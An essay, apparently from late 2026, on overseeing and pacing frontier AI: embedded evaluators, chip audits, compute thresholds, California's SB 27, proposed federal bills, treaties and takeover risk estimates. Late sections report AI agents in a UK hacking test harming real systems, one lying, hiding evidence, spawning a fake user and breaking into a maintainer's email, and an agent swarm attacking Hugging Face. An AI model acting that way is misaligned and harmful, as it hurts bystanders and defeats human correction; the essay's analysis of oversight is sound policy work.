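The November reviews came from a newer arrangement in which outside evaluators work inside a company with roughly the same access as its staff. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to this in September 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential details.

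Embedded evaluators can ask the engineer who ran an experiment what went wrong, or notice that a figure in a report leaves out a whole team. An auditor who receives documents once a year can't easily do either. Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training instead of waiting for the finished product.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not a meaningful check. METR shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might disqualify them if they were held to the rules for accountants. METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

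METR's autumn reviews, which came after Gyges wrote, are some evidence that METR will contradict its host in public. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. A company is most likely to end the arrangement when the evaluators have found something serious, which is when a government most needs them. The obvious remedy is a statute that gives the evaluators their access and lets a public body choose them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now includes embedded evaluators among his principles for federal legislation.

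He also writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this two-page document on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
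2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The third layer is weaker than what Anthropic has done, because an outside auditor need not have anything like an employee's access. The auditor also has to judge whether controls work, not measure how much of the research AI does, so a company could pass every audit while AI took over its research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

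### Counting chips and data centres

Chips are easier to check than reports because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Chipmakers know how many they have shipped, cloud companies know how many they rent out, and electricity suppliers know how much power each site draws. If a developer declares 300,000 chips but its suppliers' records add up to 350,000, the regulator can ask about the other 50,000. A leading AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including the power for servers and cooling. A site with a million chips therefore draws about 2 gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, and is too big to hide from satellites.

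Small sites are harder to detect. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 4,000 of them could do 10²⁵ operations, SB 27's threshold for a frontier model, in a month. They would draw only 8 megawatts and could sit in an unremarkable building. If a country had ten million chips and inspectors lost track of 1 percent, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of that size in a little over a day. Counting chips can put a fairly good limit on a country's total capacity, but it can't rule out a training run just above the legal threshold.

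A count of chips also doesn't show what the chips are doing, since serving customers and running AI researchers look much alike from outside. An auditor could check a company's declared split between the two by sampling computing jobs at random, with probability proportional to their size, and examining what each one did. If the company had mislabelled 5 percent of its compute, a sample of 60 jobs would include at least one mislabelled job 95 percent of the time. If it had mislabelled 1 percent, the auditor would need about 300 jobs for the same chance of detection. Checking that many is manageable, but only for someone with access to the company's records and the expertise to understand them.

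The figures are harder to obtain and check across borders. A regulator can require a company based in its country to declare the chips it rents abroad, and can check the invoices, but it has no such power over a foreign company. An American monitor would have to work out China's figures from satellite images, estimates of chip production and trade records. These methods work best for large sites and reveal little about how anyone uses the chips. A country that has bought chips in breach of US export controls also has a good reason not to let inspectors count them.

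LawAI notes that the AI Act lets EU regulators share incident information with their American counterparts, and Amodei mentions an incident hotline between the United States and China. Neither provides an inventory of chips, which an agreement on limits would need, along with rules for inspections. Both sides might accept a count of chips at large sites long before they let foreigners look at computing jobs.

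### Can a regulator know enough?

In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024), the economist Bronwyn Howell doubts that regulators will understand what they collect. In every regulated industry, companies know more about their business than the officials who oversee them. With AI, even the companies are still finding out what their systems can do. Howell also warns that the necessary experts are scarce because AI developers want to hire the same people.

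Embedded evaluators partly solve the first problem, since they see much of what the company sees. They can't solve the second, since even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what the redacted evidence meant. But a government can benefit from knowing that the compute devoted to AI agents has tripled since spring, even if it can't predict every surprise. Howell's argument is stronger against rules that assume companies can list all their risks in advance than against collecting basic figures.

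Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has a similar worry about the current enthusiasm for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An auditor can confirm that a company has 300,000 chips or that 130 people answered a survey, but cannot yet confirm in the same sense that a model is safe, and a certificate that implied otherwise would do harm. Cotra would rather have companies publish the evidence so that many researchers can work on the methods.

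Companies object that publication would give away trade secrets, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions. A government worried about runaway progress should take that objection seriously. The usual compromise is to give regulators the full figures and the public only totals. With so few leading developers, though, totals can reveal a single company's figures. If two companies did nearly all the research, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. Publishing broad ranges a few months late would protect secrets better but be less useful to outside researchers.

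The regulator's files would also attract spies. A database with the locations of chips, the abilities of unreleased models and the details of research methods might be worth more to a rival state than anything it could steal from a single company. Inspectors can reduce this risk by examining models and raw logs at the companies and taking away only the results.

Official testing can be dangerous too. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without its safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. This makes them safer but less realistic, so they may reveal less about what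 a model would do outside a test.

Money is a weaker objection. If a government put six evaluators in each of five companies and paid $500,000 a year per evaluator, including overheads, it would spend $15 million a year. That is 0.3 percent of the $5 billion that the five companies would spend on research if each only just met SB 27's threshold. It would be harder to find thirty evaluators who are good enough and to keep the companies from hiring them away.

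## Setting limits and deciding what they trigger

Good figures will not slow anything down unless someone has decided beforehand which readings call for action. A *trigger* is a reading that obliges somebody to do something, such as run more tests, wait or stop. Without one, officials would have to argue over each new figure while it was still rising. Many people in Washington and San Francisco now like the idea of "pacing" AI, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what it would mean. Most proposals use one or more of four measures:

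| Trigger | What it stands in for | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How able the finished model is likely to be | Badly: better algorithms put able models below the line |
| Tested capability | What a model could do, including harm | Tests saturate, and models may fail on purpose |
| Rate of progress | Whether institutions and safety research can keep up | Slowly, but it reveals a change late |
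| Share of AI research done by AI | How close the software feedback loop is to sustaining itself | Slowly, but companies hold the data and can shade it |

The last of these is closest to a machine-to-human ratio. Legislators have mostly chosen the first, because a company can calculate how much compute a run will use before it starts, and an auditor can check the figure against chip records.

### Compute thresholds in law

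President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two thresholds are now in force.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
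| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

Neither the European threshold nor California's requires anyone to stop building. The European presumption is rebuttable, so a developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) summarises, took effect in January 2026.

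A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more models cross it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, the pace Epoch measured up to 2023, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. A second Californian bill, AB 1, would lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would offset about 27 months of progress at that pace.

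Training compute also doesn't measure the size of the machine workforce, since a company might run a thousand copies of a model or ten million. A compute threshold is an easy way to decide which developers to examine, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are.

### Triggers based on what AI can do

A trigger can also be based directly on AI capabilities instead of on compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests tracking developers with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, supplemented by private tests, and tightening other limits if scores rise too fast. To catch sandbagging, the group would supplement the usual checks by using AI to search a company's work for signs that it had trained its models to underperform.

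A precise score makes a capability limit look more exact than it is. Estimates of GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index differ by three points, which is about two months of progress at the recent pace. A company whose model scored just above the limit would have good grounds to contest the score.

This problem is worse for an outright ban on superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would make such a ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A regulator can't wait for a finished superintelligence to fail a test, so the ban would need an earlier trigger to work.

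Assessed risk is another possible trigger, and the AI Futures Project considers it the best one in principle. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a maximum. The group's example is about 1 percent per company per month. With three companies at that maximum, the total risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months, which shows how dangerous the group thinks the alternatives are. This trigger would let a company go faster by becoming safer. But nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, and a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit that applies equally to everyone would be harder to misuse in this way.

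### Two thresholds for automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds for AI research done by AI. The thresholds came from a workshop of 20 experts from several countries, including China.

A laboratory crosses Threshold One when giving up AI agents would set back its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then it should understand every detail of how its AI systems are trained and tested that matters for safety, even if AI does the work. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse its compute, for example by starting a training run nobody approved.

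Threshold One can be expressed as a number if output is proportional to staff. Laying off half the staff would then halve output, and so would giving up AI that has doubled everyone's productivity. The threshold is therefore a doubling of productivity, which is the same as parity in AI research. By Kwa's estimates, Anthropic may already have passed it.

AI agents cross Threshold Two, which concerns runaway progress, when they could improve enough within about a year to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should be quickly telling their governments about any catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, and their security should be able to stop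 spies, or the AI itself, from stealing their software.

Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. The thresholds would be hard to use as triggers, because no company will lay off half its researchers to measure the effect, and a direct test of Threshold Two would be a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues also warn that most of the precautions take more than two years to prepare. A company that starts preparing when it reaches a threshold will therefore not have them ready in time.

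### SB 27's cap and delay

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has the most detailed pacing rules of any current bill. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027.

One limit is a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research, including training runs, experiments and the agents that help with them. The other is a delay before a new frontier model may do such research. The delay would run for a set time from the last change to the model's weights, so further training would restart it. During the delay, the company could train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research or use its output to improve how the company builds frontier models.

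The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank. The effect of a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. If ability doubles every four months, a six-month delay leaves research to models that are 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times weaker than the newest ones. In a runaway, with ability doubling every month, the same delay would be far more restrictive:

| Delay | Handicap if ability doubles every 4 months | Handicap if ability doubles every month |
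|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 512 times |

A delay therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, without anyone having to detect the acceleration first. It would put little burden on companies if the sceptics are right and no runaway is coming.

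The cap slows AI research immediately. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable. A 15 percent cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. Under the rule of thumb that Kwa uses, research would go about half as fast if people did all the labour. If agents running on the same chips did all of it, the cap would also reduce the number of agents, and research would slow by the full factor of 4.3.

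But a percentage cap allows more compute as companies buy chips. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the company in the example would be back to its original amount of research compute after 18 months. To hold the amount steady, the regulator would have to lower the percentage by about a fifth every quarter.

These differences are a good reason to use both limits. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that a cap alone is as good as a delay alone or slightly better, and that the best policy, leaving politics aside, combines the cap's immediate effect with the delay's longer-term effect.

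### Who would enforce it, and against whom

Both limits would apply to the same developers as the bill's reporting duties, namely those with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and over $1 billion in yearly frontier research spending, including pay. Senator Becker expects this to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

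From July 2027 the office could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as allowing even absolute limits on capability. He endorses it, though a year ago he would have been too worried about clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement to do so.

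Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, by seeking court orders and fines. The maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and that percentage is blank too. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion might accept $1 million a day, or 0.7 percent of its revenue over a year, as a cost of staying ahead. If the legislature filled in 1 percent, the maximum for that company would be $500 million a day.

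The April start date is ambitious. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature gets to work in earnest on 4 January. Californian laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house pass them as urgent, so an April start would need that majority within three months. Even April could be too late according to forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, one of whom gives May 2027 as his median date for an AI that fully automates AI research.

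### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues mainly object that SB 27's limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller models instead. They think algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model just below this threshold could outperform the older, larger models that the company would be allowed to use after a delay of several months.

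That claim assumes very rapid progress. Some of the largest models have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. For a model trained with a tenth of that compute to catch up in six months, training would have to become 100 times more efficient each year. Most estimates of efficiency gains are lower, though a company might also close the gap by training a small model on a large one's answers. Even if Lifland and colleagues overstate the speed, the exemption would become more valuable every year. A compute threshold is out of place in a rule about which models are good enough to do research, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

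The same threshold may let companies escape the law altogether, because only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. Large developers could also leave research to start-ups, which could use the newest models without delay and might later pass on what they learned. A ban on buying such research would be hard to enforce, since companies regularly hire people from start-ups and buy whole firms.

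### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei's November essay proposes a national version of the delay. He rejects a pause but thinks companies need to slow down for what he calls the most treacherous stretch. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes him describing recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from AI tidying up code and filtering data, as it has for years, to models building their successors with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks no company should attempt the latter.

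He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction without ending it.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how the law defines "significantly" more capable. If a 10 percent improvement were too small to trigger the wait, ten such improvements in a row would make a model 2.6 times as capable without any wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, not with the one just before it.

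Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also put off pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh reports. This delay made the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but it probably matters less than the wait. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure:

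| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on research compute | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Delaying one training run achieves little because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. A wait has a larger effect later because each generation of models starts late and delays the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for superintelligence, which the 14-day wait delays by 37 days.

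That agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. The figures are medians of very wide ranges and assume that regulators apply the wait to every small improvement, so they are better for ranking the measures than for predicting dates. By that ranking, Anthropic's voluntary steps are small, and even the proposed legal minimum would gain only months. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

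### Bills in Congress

Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, or its internal training and use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft bill to lawmakers, which Hashim (2026) analysed in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would be instructed to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block the model. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of the draft that overrode state laws.

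Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, because it would set standards for the outside evaluators who judge a company's models, whereas Anthropic's draft let those evaluators certify themselves. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in what would trigger the regulator to act.

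The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge case by case whether to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A release is easy to define, but internal use can start much earlier, which is also a weakness of CAISI's tests. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that addresses pace directly. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

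A limit on growth doesn't need updating each time models improve. If the law allowed ten points a year on Epoch's index, about half the recent pace, the same rule could apply at a score of 180 and at 220. But capability could still rise slowly past any level, however dangerous, so a growth limit needs a separate trigger that can halt progress altogether.

Federal law could also weaken the states' efforts. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California's package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is stricter than SB 27, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

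### International limits

A limit in one country can last only as long as that country's lead over other countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so it thinks an American limit could provide about a year of extra time, while an international one could provide years or even decades.

The best-known treaty proposals base their limits on compute. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper addressed to the governments at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, recommends a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time. Only a joint international laboratory could exceed the limit. Developers would have to show that their work was safe before starting any run above a lower "danger threshold".

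If algorithms kept improving at the rate measured up to 2023, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have when Miotti made the proposal. That is around the scale of GPT-4, so a limit set at ChatGPT's level would by now allow a considerably better model. A ban on larger runs would probably also have slowed the search for better algorithms, but not ended it.

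The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, tries to close this gap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². It would prohibit research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, including research on better training algorithms. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be hard to break the ban with a small unmonitored cluster. Inspectors would have to monitor what researchers study as well as how chips are used, which is far more intrusive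 than monitoring chips alone.

*Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping AI systems at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. The cap on running speed comes closer than any other to limiting the original machine-to-human ratio. If a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimates, the cap would limit each AI system to the raw computing power of 10,000 people. On Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, the limit would be a million people. Better software would still let a system do more with the same computing power.

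Aguirre (2025, Chapter 8) explains how the chips themselves could enforce such caps. A chip could be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also run only for a licensed number of operations and then stop until it received a new permit. Phones already use similar security hardware to block unapproved software. Governments would need to trust whoever issued the permits, and older chips without these features would remain in use for years.

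### How far below the danger level to act

A trigger set at the danger level goes off too late, because the measure keeps rising while officials respond. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year and the response takes *T* years, then:

highest safe trigger = danger level ÷ g^T

If the machine-to-human ratio grows 25-fold a year and the response takes six months, *g^T* is √25, or 5, so the trigger must sit at one fifth of the danger level. The necessary margin rises steeply with slower responses:

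| Time to respond | Trigger, if the ratio grows 5-fold a year | Trigger, if it grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1/1.5 of the danger level | 1/2.2 |
| 6 months | 1/2.2 | 1/5 |
| 12 months | 1/5 | 1/25 |
| 18 months | 1/11 | 1/125 |
| 24 months | 1/25 | 1/625 |

The response time runs from when the data were collected to when companies have complied. If the newest figure is three months old and officials need another six months, the margin at 25-fold annual growth is a factor of 11, rather than the 5 needed for six months alone. If the figure might also be too low by a factor of two, the margin is 22. For a measure that rises by a steady amount, the margin is subtracted from the danger level. Epoch's index has been rising by about 18 points a year, so a six-month response needs a trigger about nine points below the danger level.

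An 18-month preparation period, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, would require a trigger so low that it would be almost the same as acting now. Preparing the response is much easier than estimating the danger level more precisely. Miotti recommends regular drills in which regulators practise halting a training run and withdrawing a model. The drills would also show how long a response takes, which nobody currently knows.

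Slowing progress a little at an early stage has a similar benefit. If a waiting period or a cap cut growth from 25-fold to 5-fold a year, a six-month response would need only a 2.2-fold margin, and officials could wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic.

The danger level is uncertain. For the ratio in AI research, estimates of the tipping point range from 1.1 to 14, and some models have no tipping point. If a response takes six months and the ratio grows 25-fold a year, the corresponding triggers are 0.2 and 2.8. Kwa's estimates for Anthropic, between 0.8 and 1.5, are well above the lower trigger and well below the higher one.

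### False alarms and missed alarms

A low trigger causes more false alarms. Even the rule of acting only when three of four independent signals agree has a 3 percent false alarm rate. If a regulator applied that rule every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years with no real acceleration would be more than 40 percent. If real accelerations began in one quarter out of twenty, about two alarms in five would be false.

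How probable an acceleration must be before the regulator imposes a limit depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If missing a real acceleration would do 20 times as much harm as a needless limit, the regulator should act whenever the probability of a real one is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If the two errors were equally harmful, it should wait until an acceleration was more likely than not. People who disagree about the right trigger often agree about the evidence but weigh these harms differently.

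One trigger doesn't have to do everything. A false alarm that leads to a month of extra tests does little damage, while one that halts an industry might discredit the whole system, so cheap measures can have low triggers and expensive ones high triggers. For a tipping point at a research ratio of 5 and growth of 25-fold a year, a schedule might look like this:

| Research ratio | Time left at that growth rate | Response |
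|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | Test models before internal use and rehearse a shutdown |
| 1 | 6 months | Require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
| 2.2 | 3 months | Cap research compute at 15 percent |

Kwa's central estimate would already put Anthropic on the second step. The schedule also assumes that each measure takes effect within the time left. A 15 percent cap would not take effect in time if companies could delay it in court for six months.

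A limit also needs a rule for ending it. If a cap succeeds, the readings may fall back below the trigger, and a law that then lifted the cap automatically would let the problem return. In Larsen and Dean's example, going from 15 percent back to 64 percent would immediately multiply research compute 4.3-fold. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and worries that a treaty's collapse could set off a very fast takeoff. A safer rule would raise the cap in small steps, each after independent tests of the latest models, and pause again if progress sped up more than expected.

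## Whether to regulate before a tipping point

Triggers and caps are worth designing only if governments should limit AI development before a tipping point. The case that they should rests on six claims:

1. Machine thinking will come to dwarf human thinking.
2. Beyond some level, people could no longer correct the machines' mistakes.
3. That loss would be hard to reverse.
4. Waiting for proof would mean waiting too long.
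5. Rules can slow the approach at an acceptable cost.
6. Acting first wouldn't hand the lead to someone worse.

A regulator doesn't need to be certain of the first four claims, which describe the danger. If it is 80 percent sure of each, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 41 percent. That is far above the 5 percent at which it should act if missing a real danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The last two claims, which describe the remedy, need firmer support. If rules cost too much or help a worse developer, regulating could do more harm than doing nothing, even if the danger is real.

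### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

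Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die as a result. If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip".

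A week later, in an interview published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. The figures are fairly consistent, since a 50 percent risk over three years is about 21 percent a year if the risk is constant.

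Christiano's estimates are still one person's judgment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence of fast progress but not direct evidence that AI systems would seize power. The superforecasters surveyed in 2025 gave far lower probabilities for extreme events, though they answered before most of that progress. A government shouldn't treat 10 percent as a measurement, but it also can't dismiss the number as a sales pitch, because Christiano's main recommendation is that the leading companies stop part of their research.

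### Will machine work dwarf human work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can enlarge an AI by adding more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

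Unlike most work, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. There are limits to how quickly researchers can invent methods, companies can turn them into products, and other organisations can rearrange their work around those products.

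This is a good objection to forecasts about the whole economy. It is much weaker for AI research, because the companies that invent the methods also use them and can put a new model to work the same day. The two ratios could move at very different speeds. Suppose both start at 0.01. If machine work in the wider economy doubles every two years, parity is about 13 years away. If machine work in AI research grows 25-fold a year, parity there is less than a year and a half away. Machines could therefore overtake people in AI laboratories, which is enough to make a runaway possible, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals and law firms.

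### Could people still correct mistakes?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, doubts that people can supervise something much more intelligent than they are. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him comparing the task to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". He also says there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

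In human institutions, people often control experts whose work they couldn't do. Shareholders control engineers, and ministers control generals and epidemiologists. But engineers need their wages, can go to prison, and have rivals who would expose their mistakes. An AI system might have none of these reasons to behave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI as a tool, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. Whether that is possible depends partly on how AI systems respond to being controlled.

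Britain's AI Security Institute saw an example of this in the hacking exercise that affected real systems. According to Christiano, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site, where a human maintainer obstructed it. The agent lied, hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a satisfied user, and broke into the maintainer's email. The episode shows that a system can resist correction without anyone telling it to, though not that correction is impossible, since people found out and the institute changed its tests.

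Sheer volume is a separate difficulty, and here the machine-to-human ratio matters directly. Let *R* be the ratio of machine work to human work, and *c* the time needed to check a piece of work as a fraction of the time a person would need to do it. If people did nothing but check, then:

share of machine work they could check = 1 / (R × c), up to a maximum of 1

If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, people could check everything machines do at a ratio of 10 to 1. At Musk's ratio of 99 to 1, they could check about 10 percent, or 2 percent if they spent only a fifth of their time on it. Checking 2 percent would soon reveal a mistake that a machine repeated thousands of times, but it would miss a single disastrous mistake 98 percent of the time.

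Machines can check other machines, so the argument depends on whether people can build checkers they trust. Hinton worries that training rewards an AI for answers people like, which isn't the same as making it want what they want. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 percent. But they probably wouldn't fail independently, because all of them have to cope with an AI that may be cleverer than its testers. Developers would also need to know which one had worked.

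### Could people take control back?

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation that people can't stop, so it is irreversible. It is unclear whether AI systems would reach that point or would first do enough damage that people shut them down.

Dario Amodei's main example falls in between. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he discusses the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could recover by disconnecting and rebuilding machines, at enormous expense.

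Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare for such shocks by making society more resilient, so that failures spread less and recovery is faster. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is one example. Resilience works well when the damage ends once the attack does, but less well against an opponent that watches the repairs and adapts to them, as a capable swarm might.

Smaller disasters could also serve as warnings, and some evidence suggests that they do. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and the White House accord followed within three weeks of his essay. But by early December no country had passed a binding limit on the pace of development. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says he wants governments to act "instead of waiting for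 another warning shot".

People could undo a gradual loss of influence as long as they kept the skills and legal power to do the work themselves. The claim that loss of control is hard to reverse is therefore more convincing for a hostile superintelligence than for a ministry that has automated its paperwork.

### How much evidence is enough

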